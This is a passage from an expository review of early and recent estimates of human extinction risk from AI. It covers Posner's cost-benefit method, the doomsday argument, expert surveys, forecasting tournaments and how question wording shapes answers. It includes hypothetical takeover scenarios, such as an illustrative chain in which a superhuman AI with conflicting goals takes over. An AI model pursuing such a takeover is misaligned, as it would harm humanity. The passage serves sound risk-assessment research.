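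### Posner's costs and benefits

Richard Posner was a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law. His book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) was about events with extreme consequences and indeterminate probabilities, as *Thinking about the indeterminate* in Issues in Science and Technology describes them. He wanted to show that governments could still analyse such events by comparing the expected cost of a disaster with the cost of preventing it.

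According to Parson's *The Big One* (2007), a review in an economics journal, Posner began with a wide range of dangers and quickly dismissed most of them, some because they were too small and others because they would need decades of scientific advance to become real threats. The second group included superintelligent machines that attack or enslave people, and self-replicating nanobots. Posner kept asteroids, an accident in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism.

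*Posner's Catastrophes and Ours* (2006), a hostile libertarian review, reports that Posner worried that superintelligent robots might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us", and that he discussed the film *The Matrix* at some length. But he seems never to have given the danger a probability. Bostrom noted in 2009 that Posner gave no number even for the total risk, which he rated only as "significant". Peter (2005), in *Catastrophe*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, praised Posner's summary of the risks but was disappointed that he gave so little attention to AI.

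Posner's method needs two numbers, the cost of the disaster and its probability. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, a little under $100,000 for each person alive in 2004, so it includes almost nothing for the future generations who mattered most to Bostrom. The probability is much harder to find. Parson points out that asteroids are the only one of the four risks whose probability anyone can measure objectively, by tracking objects in space and studying old craters.

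There were no such measurements for the accelerator. Physicists had considered whether a collision might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it until the Earth was a dense ball about 100 metres across. Nearly all of them thought this impossible or close to it. Two teams calculated upper limits on the risk, using the Moon's survival of billions of years of cosmic ray strikes. One team's limit was 1 in 500 million a year and the other's was 1 in 500,000. Multiplying by $600 trillion gives an expected loss of at most $1.2 million a year under the first limit, which a government might reasonably ignore, and at most $1.2 billion a year under the second, which it could not reasonably ignore.

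Posner persuaded Parson that all four dangers should be taken more seriously, but Parson thought the case rested on separate arguments for each danger, and that Posner had applied his general method thinly and unevenly. His treatment of AI is a good example of this unevenness. Posner maintained that his method was useful even when the probabilities were little better than speculation, so a lack of data was no reason to leave AI out. Distance in time is a better reason, but not a sufficient one, because at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a loss 50 years away still counts for more than a fifth of its full value.

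If Posner had included AI, even a 1 percent risk of extinction over a century would have implied a large expected loss. That risk is about 0.01 percent a year, and 0.01 percent of the $600 trillion he assigned to extinction is $60 billion. He could reasonably have replied that nobody in 2004 knew how to spend that much on making future machines safer, which was more or less McCarthy's position in 1972. But by the same method, a research programme costing $1 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the annual risk by as little as one in 600 million.

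## How the early estimates were made, compared

Posner wanted probabilities for the dangers he analysed but gave none for AI, and neither did the other early writers. This table lists the best-known odds from before 2005. It includes Good's forecast and Michie's poll because they are the only entries about machines alone.

| Author and year | Claim | Outcome | Causes covered | Time horizon | Method |
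|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "More probable than not" | Somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine | AI | To 2000 | One person's judgement |
| Michie, 1973 | About half said "negligible", most others "substantial", a few "overwhelming" | Takeover, undefined | AI | None | Poll |
| Gott, 1993 | 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years | Extinction | All | In the claim itself | Abstract argument |
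| Leslie, 1996 (article) | About 5%, raised to 40% | Extinction | All | Five centuries | Judgement, then the doomsday argument |
| Leslie, 1996 (book) | Chance of survival "perhaps as high as 70 per cent" | Extinction | All | Five centuries | Judgement, probably with the doomsday argument |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | "A better than even chance of making it through" | Merging with machines before a disaster | All except natural disasters | About a century | One person's judgement |
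| Bostrom, 2002 | "Setting this probability lower than 25% would be misguided" | Existential catastrophe | All | None | One person's judgement |
| Rees, 2003 | "No better than 50-50" | Survival of present civilisation | All, chiefly new technology | To 2100 | One person's judgement |

None of the estimates in the table gives the risk of extinction from AI alone. Gott and Leslie estimated the risk of extinction from all causes. Good estimated the probability that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, and Michie's respondents judged the risk of a machine takeover, which people might survive.

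### Judgement, argument and poll

Kurzweil, Bostrom and Rees reviewed the dangers and chose a figure that seemed right to them. Leslie reached his 5 percent the same way, then used the doomsday argument to raise it to 40 percent. Gott used an abstract argument and considered no dangers. Michie collected other people's judgements and counted them.

Bostrom is a borderline case. Beard and colleagues think he started from abstract arguments and adjusted the result to fit the balance of evidence. They may be right, but he published no calculation that would confirm it.

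A person who judges the dangers as a whole can use everything they know and needs no research budget. But none of these writers said how sure they were. Leslie, for example, could have written that his best guess was 30 percent and that he would be surprised if a better-informed person put the risk below 10 or above 60 percent. Beard and colleagues report that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably.

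Even the hedges included in these estimates can get lost when others repeat the figures. Rowe and Beard (2018) observe in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, an earlier draft of the same review, that policymakers and journalists tend to turn a range or a bound into a single number. A philosopher similarly turned Leslie's tentative 70 percent chance of survival into a flat 30 percent risk.

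None of the early writers divided a figure into conditional steps, such as the chance that somebody builds superhuman AI and the chance of extinction if they do. This makes it hard to know how new evidence should change the estimate. If a reader of Rees's book had later learned that engineering a germ was easier than Rees supposed, she could not have known whether to raise his estimate from 50 percent to 51 or to 70. Bostrom said that finding independently evolved life on another planet would make him more pessimistic, but he did not connect it to his 25 percent.

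The doomsday argument includes a rule for updating, but the only evidence it uses is a person's birth rank, which everyone already knows, so after one adjustment there is almost nothing left to learn. The result also varies widely with the assumptions. According to Beard and colleagues, published versions range from a chance of less than 2.5 percent that humanity ends within 5,100 years to a 20 percent chance that it ends within a century. Few authors show this variation by repeating the calculation with different assumptions. Recording the results is also tricky. Aird lists Gott's figure as 5 percent, but half of that is the chance that humanity will last more than 7.8 million years, which is not a risk.

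A poll can improve on individual opinion because some people's mistakes cancel out other people's. Michie lost much of this benefit by offering three words with no numbers attached. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also uses words, but it gives each one a probability range. "Unlikely" means 0 to 33 percent, for example, and "very unlikely" means 0 to 10 percent. The IPCC separately states how confident it is, based on the amount of evidence and how far experts agree. With similar definitions, readers could have turned Michie's results into rough probabilities.

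Michie came close to a better method at Villa Serbelloni, where he gave each participant one questionnaire for the first day and another for the last. The RAND Corporation had developed a more careful version of this idea, the Delphi technique, in the 1950s. A panel answers the same questions in two or more rounds. Between rounds, an organiser circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and people with extreme answers have to justify them. Michie's participants argued face to face, so a confident speaker may have had more influence than a well-informed one.

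### Beard, Rowe and Fox's review

Beard and colleagues' 66 sources cover 13 kinds of hazard and include Gott, Leslie, Bostrom and Rees. The researchers started with three existing collections of literature on existential risk, then followed up references and asked colleagues. The sample therefore reflects what people in the field were reading, not everything published.

About 30 of the sources (45 percent) relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. One of the AI sources also used a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster through the failures that could produce it. A fault tree makes the reasoning visible, but someone still has to supply the probabilities, which for AI have to come largely from opinion.

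The review rates each method from very low to high on four criteria. Rigour is how well the method uses the limited evidence, and uncertainty is how well it handles doubt and bias. Accessibility is how easily a small research group can use it. Utility is whether the results are credible and help people make decisions.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
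| Analytical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Individual opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

By these ratings, Leslie's adjustment made his estimate worse. Beard and colleagues accept that an abstract argument can help someone choose a starting probability when there is little other evidence, and they cite Leslie as someone who used it this way. But in his newspaper article, Leslie started from the dangers and applied the argument afterwards.

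The ratings are themselves opinions and can change quickly. In 2018, Rowe and Beard gave individual opinion a high mark for its ability to handle uncertainty, but the 2020 version gives it the lowest mark available. The early estimates support the later rating, because hardly any of the people who made them stated a range and a degree of confidence, though they were free to do so.

Beard and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every purpose. They would like researchers to use structured elicitation more often, and say AI particularly needs it because most of the existing evidence comes from unstructured surveys.

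Seth Baum, the executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), published a friendly reply, which he introduces in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He proposed dividing the question in two:

P(existential catastrophe from an event) = P(event) × P(the event is severe enough, if it happens)

The second probability depends on how well the survivors cope, so estimating it takes different expertise from estimating the first. Rees came close to estimating both. He put the chance of a terrible setback at 50 percent and thought it unlikely that everyone would die. If "unlikely" meant that 2 percent of such setbacks would kill everyone, the risk of extinction from them would be 1 percent, one-fiftieth of the 50 percent that people quote.

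Baum also found that methods that are easier to use tend to give worse results. He argued that people need a probability for only some decisions. For example, a government can reasonably adopt a cheap precaution without knowing whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent.

In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), the reviewers broadly agreed with him that there is a trade-off between ease and quality, but thought researchers could easily improve on both. This is plausible for individual opinion, since Rees could have used one more sentence to say how likely he thought extinction was. The reviewers also noted that whether something is an "existential catastrophe" can be partly a value judgement. This affects Bostrom's figure more than Leslie's, because people can agree that everyone is alive and still disagree about whether humanity has lost its potential.

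### Breaking a risk into steps

The researchers Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel compared methods for estimating extinction risk in 2013. They used the term "holistic" for an estimate that someone makes by considering everything at once, and discussed several ways to improve on it. One is to divide the risk into mutually exclusive threats and estimate each, much as Bracewell wanted Leslie to do. Another is to imagine ways humanity might die out, ask how typical each is of all possible futures, and continue until no important new ones come to mind.

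A third method, evidential reasoning, lets a person leave some probability unassigned. In an example from Beard and colleagues, humans' ability to adapt suggests a 30 percent probability that we will survive the next 1,000 years and a 10 percent probability that we will not. The other 60 percent stays unassigned because this piece of evidence doesn't settle the question. The person assigns probabilities this way for each piece of evidence and then combines them with a formula, so that others can see what each piece contributed.

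Tonn and Stiefel also considered Bayesian networks, which link events by conditional probabilities. The simplest possible network is a single chain. In this invented example, each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds superhuman AI this century | 60% | 60% |
| Its goals conflict with human survival | 30% | 18% |
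| It takes over | 40% | 7.2% |
| Everybody dies | 50% | 3.6% |

Someone who thinks people would never survive such a takeover can replace the last 50 percent with 100 percent and get 7.2 percent. News can also change the estimate. If somebody builds superhuman AI, the first step becomes certain and the total rises to 6 percent, even if nobody has learned anything new about the AI's goals.

The total is less precise than it looks. Lowering all four probabilities by ten percentage points reduces it to 1.2 percent, and raising them by ten increases it to 8.4 percent. Few people could say with confidence whether a step has a 30 or a 40 percent chance, so the estimate is better given as a range, from about 1 to 8 percent.

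A chain also covers only one route to disaster, and this one leaves out people who use an obedient machine to make a weapon. *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) used six premises to estimate a risk of about 5 percent by 2070. In a comment, Rob Bensinger pointed out that its author treated that figure as roughly the total probability of existential catastrophe. That is reasonable only if routes that skip one of the six premises add very little to the risk.

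Tonn and Stiefel recommended using all the methods and showing the results to a panel of experts before asking for their overall judgement. Beard and colleagues feared that this would blend different perspectives and require more resources than most researchers had. Their second worry seems justified, because researchers were not using even the less demanding methods well.

### Reasons the figures may be too high or too low

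Bostrom suggested that worried people are more likely to write about extinction. This could make the average published estimate much higher than the average among experts, even if every author reports an honest opinion. For example, ten of 100 experts might put the risk at 40 percent and the other 90 at 2 percent. If five of the worried experts and one of the others each write a book, the average estimate in the six books is about 34 percent, while the average among all 100 experts is 5.8 percent.

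Audiences also select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median near 50 percent among people who attended a discussion of the subject at Harvard, against 5 percent among AI researchers, though differences in wording and date may explain part of the gap. Selection can favour optimists too, since people who expect great benefits from a technology also write books about it. Kurzweil's odds seem like those of an enthusiast who had examined the dangers closely.

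The early estimates are not independent either. Leslie commented on Bostrom's paper before Bostrom published his 25 percent, so their similar figures should not be counted as separate evidence. Aird gives the same warning about the later estimates in his database. Mistakes cancel out only if people make different ones. In an extreme example from November 2026, Kauk asked 241 AI language models for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. He thinks the answers probably reflected what people had written, including published polls. Asking another thousand models would not make the result much more reliable.

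Several psychological biases could raise an estimate. People tend to give an event a higher probability when someone lists the ways it could happen, an effect psychologists call unpacking. A reader who has just read through Leslie's 23 dangers may therefore think extinction more likely than someone who heard only the general question. People also overestimate dangers that they can easily picture. A pessimistic person may also overestimate every risk. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for engineered germs and nuclear weapons. If temperament explains part of this, an estimate that adds up the risks from all causes includes the same error several times.

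Other pressures lower the figures. A list leaves out dangers nobody has thought of, and experts may fear looking foolish. When the researcher David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural epidemic that killed a billion people, they disputed that it could happen. He asked them to describe the properties such a disease would need, and eventually all but one accepted that it was possible, but they still did not want him to quote them. Computer scientists of the 1970s probably had similar reasons to avoid predicting the end of the world.

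Selection is probably the strongest of these effects on the early figures, because so few people published one. It suggests that the figures are higher than a broad group of informed people would have given at the time, but they may not be higher than the true risk, since that group might have been wrong. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) called for a more diverse field, which would at least show how much the estimates depend on who makes them.

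### Whether to give a number at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability only by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory, or a record of good judgement. Astronomers can use the first two for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no similar past events and no such theory to use.

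A good forecasting record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives an answer below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. A record of ordinary predictions therefore can't show whether someone who says 1 percent should have said one in a million. The early figures are much larger than 1 percent, and anyone who gave a 30 percent chance to a hundred very unlikely events would soon have a visibly poor record, but nobody can build up a record on human extinctions.

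Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such forecasts to justify costly policies, because they think citizens deserve an explanation they can examine. They have no objection to the forecasts as an academic exercise. Some forecasters acknowledge that their own figures are unstable. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Aird quotes, said of his estimates, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers."

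The best argument for giving a rough number is that words can conceal disagreement, as "substantial" may have done in Michie's poll. Numbers also let people compare dangers and decide which to work on first. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* recommends stating uncertainty as a probability distribution, and describes a long dispute in California that ended after someone introduced a model. Twenty of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan once they could argue about particular assumptions. Their agreement doesn't prove that the model was right, but it is useful to know which assumptions people dispute.

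How good an estimate must be depends on its purpose. Rowe and Beard distinguish between predicting a catastrophe, deciding which risk deserves priority, and getting people to cooperate. An insurer needs an accurate prediction, whereas a campaigner may need only a bound that everyone accepts. Bostrom and Rees were mainly trying to get people to pay attention, so "at least 25 percent" or "no better than 50-50" was adequate. Problems arise when someone uses the figure for another purpose. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change used a 10 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 to help set a discount rate, the rate at which economists reduce the value of future benefits. Rowe and Beard include this figure in their catalogue of estimates, but Aird leaves it out because Stern did not mean it as an estimate.

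### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have begun to supply some of what the early estimates lacked, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* found in 2025 that there was still no standard method for calculating p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divided that probability into four components and reported no known survey of experts on any of them.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends treating expert opinion as a prior and updating it with evidence, such as tests of new AI models. Suppose an expert puts the risk of a disaster at 5 percent, and a model then fails a safety test. If that failure is twice as likely when the disaster is coming as when it is not, the odds of the disaster rise from 1:19 to 2:19, or about 9.5 percent. The "twice as likely" figure is hard to justify, and would usually be another expert judgement.

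The Delphi study that Beard and colleagues wanted now exists, though it doesn't estimate extinction risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. They spread their probability over five levels of harm, once for business as usual and once for a world that takes practical precautions. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With precautions, five remained above 10 percent. These estimates have a time horizon, a stated condition and some measure of uncertainty, which Bostrom's figure lacks.

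However, its definition of catastrophe is much broader than his. It includes more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. The experts could therefore have given the same answers even if they thought human extinction was impossible.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes asking experts for more than a probability. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know that between one and four of the six sides have a star. A probability of one in three, based on the sides you have seen, doesn't show how little you know. Lohn would therefore ask experts how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, how strong the evidence against it is, and how much they don't know, with the three answers adding up to 100 percent. The probability is the evidence for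 a catastrophe divided by the total evidence for and against.

Leslie's 5 percent could have meant 5 points of evidence for extinction, 95 against and no ignorance. It could also have meant half a point for, 9.5 against and 90 points of ignorance. In the second case, moving half a point from ignorance to evidence for extinction would raise the estimate to 9.5 percent. In the first case there is no ignorance to move, and shifting half a point from evidence against to evidence for would raise the estimate only to 5.5 percent. Lohn's extra questions would have shown how easily Leslie might change his mind.

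The new answers would still be guesses, as Lohn acknowledges, and different rules for combining them can give strange results. He considers two independent experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer reflects ignorance, their combined certainty is 32 percent. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, it is 3 or 4 percent, depending on the rule. Applying the same two readings to Leslie's 30 percent and Bostrom's 25 percent would give 48 percent or about 13 percent. Those figures don't account for the fact that the two men were estimating different outcomes and knew each other's work.

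## How the early figures compare with later surveys

Since 2008, researchers have asked several thousand people to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI alone, or something close to it, a figure the early writers did not give. Most of the median estimates are 10 percent or lower, well below the figures that Leslie, Bostrom and Rees gave, but the researchers rarely asked the same questions that those three had been answering.

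### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The most recent probabilities come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period were dead by the end of it. The panel considered two scenarios. If AI progress is slow, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. If it is rapid, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The experts' median answers were:

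| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe of this size would kill more than 800 million people but could leave billions alive. Extinction would also count as such a catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster can't consider extinction by AI more likely, unless she expects humanity to dwindle over more than five years, as Moravec did in 1978. Some forecasters thought smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050 at 62 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 70 percent.

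To get one figure for 2100 from the table, a reader needs a probability for each scenario. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a 23 percent probability of rapid progress by 2030, but it corrected the wording after readers objected in a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert could answer 23 percent while being certain that most of the panel would not choose that scenario, so the figure is not the scenario's probability.

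Other recent surveys asked about attitudes. Tech Brew (2025) describes a University College London (UCL) poll of 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Of those polled, 54 percent thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33 percent thought the two were about equal, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. The same team asked, "What worries you most about AI?" *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation) concludes that existential threats were not most researchers' main worry. A researcher could still give extinction a fairly high probability, such as 5 percent, and worry most about misinformation because she can already see it happening.

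Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. But that is a view about policy, and someone could hold it whether they put the risk of extinction at 2 percent or 60 percent.

The most often quoted survey figures for extinction still date from October 2023. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but a year later she described its results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

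### From the Oxford conference to AI Impacts

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom carried out the first survey with a separate figure for AI. At a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008, they informally asked participants to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate was 5 percent for extinction by superintelligent AI and 19 percent for extinction from all causes.

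Participants also gave a 5 percent chance that such an AI would kill at least a billion people. They apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. By contrast, they gave war a 30 percent chance of killing a billion people but only a 4 percent chance of causing extinction. Some participants may have meant blank answers as zeros, but Sandberg and Bostrom left these out, so the medians may be too high. The question excluded disasters after 2100, disasters short of extinction, and AI that was less than superintelligent, as a commenter on a later survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, pointed out.

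Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They asked respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, they gave the worst outcome 18 percent.

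That average depends heavily on who replied. About two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences organised by Müller and Bostrom, and the two conference groups put the probability of existential catastrophe at 18 and 24 percent on average. Respondents from the hundred most cited authors in AI averaged 8 percent, and those from a Greek association of AI researchers averaged 6 percent. The Greek association's members made up nearly half of the people invited, but only a tenth of them replied. If everyone had replied and each group's average had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been about 12 percent.

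The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI research, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more responses. They found no sign in these that people who ignored the poll expected advanced AI later than those who answered it, but three responses are very few, and they compared only the predicted dates, not the estimates of catastrophe.

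Grace's surveys went to researchers who had published papers at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with the 2016 round. The table shows these surveys and a 2022 forecasting tournament.

| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | Outcome | Time horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
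| Oxford, 2008 | Conference participants | Unknown | Extinction by superintelligent AI | 2100 | Median 5% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | 31% | Existential catastrophe, if the machine exists | Long run | Mean 18% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 AI authors | 21% | "Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", if the machine exists | Long run | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 AI authors | 17% | Same as 2016 | Long run | Median 5% |
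| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI authors | 15% | Extinction or similar disempowerment by AI | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts and superforecasters | Not applicable | Extinction by AI | 2100 | Medians 3% and 0.38% |

In 2022, AI researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In 2023, that date moved to 2047, but the median probability of "extremely bad" outcomes stayed at 5 percent. The earlier date need not change that figure, because the question about outcomes assumes that such machines exist and sets no deadline.

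The low response rate is a bigger worry. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't concerned about AI may not have opened the survey. If the 85 percent who didn't respond would have put the risk at 2 percent on average, the mean for everyone invited would have been about 4 percent instead of 16. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring. But they could compare only characteristics they knew for everyone invited, and those didn't include views on extinction.

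People who choose to forecast AI are often much more worried than AI researchers. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of participants gave more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes. When Grace's team asked researchers who had published on AI a similar question in 2023, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance.

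### Why the mean is three times the median

In the 2023 survey, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. A few high answers can cause a gap like this. Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 76 percent. The median, or middle answer, is 5 percent, but the mean is 16 percent, and more than half of it comes from the 76 percent answer.

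If the person who answered 76 percent lowers their answer to 22, the mean falls from 16 to 10 percent and the median stays at 5. If the person with the middle answer instead raises it from 5 to 10 percent, the median doubles, but the mean rises only to 16.6.

If a group's typical answer is low, its mean will usually be above its median, because answers can't go below zero but can go as high as 100 percent. Kauk calculates that the middle 90 percent of the actual answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

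The median shows what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is the probability you would assign if you were going to adopt the view of one randomly chosen respondent but didn't yet know which. Someone who suspects that the highest answers are careless has a good reason to prefer the median. But if the worried minority has understood something the others have missed, the median will barely reflect it.

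Müller and Bostrom's 18 percent is a mean, while the 5 percent from 2016 is a median, so the difference does not by itself show that experts became much less worried in three years. The 2023 mean of 16.2 percent is close to Müller and Bostrom's, though the questions and the people were different.

### How the wording changed the answers

In 2023 Grace's team gave three versions of the extinction question to different, randomly chosen respondents:

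| What the respondent estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Adding a 100-year limit slightly lowered the mean, as it should. The question about control should have lowered it too, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, but the mean rose instead. The difference in means is probably too large to be due to chance in who got which question. A likely explanation is that the words "inability to control" gave people a specific scenario to imagine.

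The doubling of the median exaggerates this effect. Most people answer in round numbers such as 1, 5 and 10, so a modest change in opinion can push the median from one round number to the next. Depending on the wording, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The 51 percent must come from the question about control, the only one with a median as high as 10.

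*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* attributes the 38 percent figure to the "extremely bad" question. This is surprising because that question assumes that AI already outperforms people at everything, which should make disaster more likely. But respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, as in Müller and Bostrom's poll. Assigning some probability to three or four better outcomes may have left them with less for the worst.

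Questions about dates were even more sensitive to wording. Grace's team gave some people a number of years and asked how likely machines were to outperform humans at every task by then. They gave others a probability and asked for the number of years. The chance reached 50% after 34 years with the first method and after 17 with the second. The team also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which sounds nearly the same as every task. The 50% date was 2116 for occupations, compared with 2047 for tasks. A researcher who believed the 2116 date would have little reason to expect superhuman machines to kill everyone by 2100.

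According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the organisers of the Harvard discussion added a note about AI developing "unimpeded" to Grace's question and offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank space. Both changes may have contributed to the audience's much higher answers.

### Superforecasters and specialists

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams, and the organisers paid for good forecasts and persuasive arguments. Their final median estimates of extinction by 2100 were:

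| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The gap between the specialists and the superforecasters over AI gets the most attention, and in percentage points it is far larger than their gap over nuclear war. But the ratio between their estimates is almost as large for nuclear war, so much of the disagreement seems to be about extinction in general rather than AI in particular. Some of it may reflect who took part. About 42 percent of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

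Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, which summarises an Economist article, gives two further reasons. The groups disagreed about how society would respond to dangerous AI and how far human intelligence could deal with the risks. Superforecasters accepted that AI could make other dangers worse, but were less sure about the dangers specific to AI.

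The superforecasters and specialists also disagreed about how soon powerful AI would arrive, but this can explain only part of the gap. When superforecasters assumed that it would exist by 2070, their estimate of extinction by AI rose more than fourfold, to about 1.6 percent. That is about half of the 3 percent the specialists gave without that assumption.

The two groups' estimates barely converged over months of discussion. If each side had treated the other as equally well informed, the superforecasters' estimate should have risen and the specialists' should have fallen. Perhaps each side thought it knew why the other was wrong, with specialists suspecting that superforecasters relied on past trends that no longer applied, and superforecasters suspecting that specialists had chosen their careers because they were already worried.

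The question materials also included earlier estimates, such as Toby Ord's 10 percent for AI. One participant suspected that people had treated this figure as the highest respectable answer. If so, some of the higher forecasts might have been even higher without it.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried again with 22 people who disagreed especially strongly. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried participants put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would bring their views closer. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point.

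The sceptics and the worried group disagreed much less over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. This outcome is broader than an existential catastrophe, so the longer period does not entirely explain the change. But the change suggests that many sceptics doubted that the danger would come soon more than they doubted that it existed.

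By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's short-range questions. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and that both were clearly more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology and underestimated progress in AI.

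The superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the specialists did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

This removes superforecasters' usually better predictions as a reason to prefer their extinction figure, but it does not show that the specialists' figure is right. The specialists also expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and being able to predict an AI's mathematics scores does not mean being able to predict whether it will kill people. Still, superforecasters who raised their estimate fourfold when assuming powerful AI by 2070 would presumably have given a higher figure in 2022 if they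 had known how fast AI was about to improve.

### Leslie's figure as a rate per century

The tournament's all-cause estimates are the closest later match to Leslie's, since both concern extinction from every danger. The periods differ, however. Spread evenly over five centuries, Leslie's 30 percent comes to 1 − 0.7^(1/5), or about 6.9 percent per century. The tournament covered 78 years, from 2022 to 2100, for which the same rate gives 1 − 0.7^(78/500), or 5.4 percent. The same method works for the two estimates in his newspaper article:

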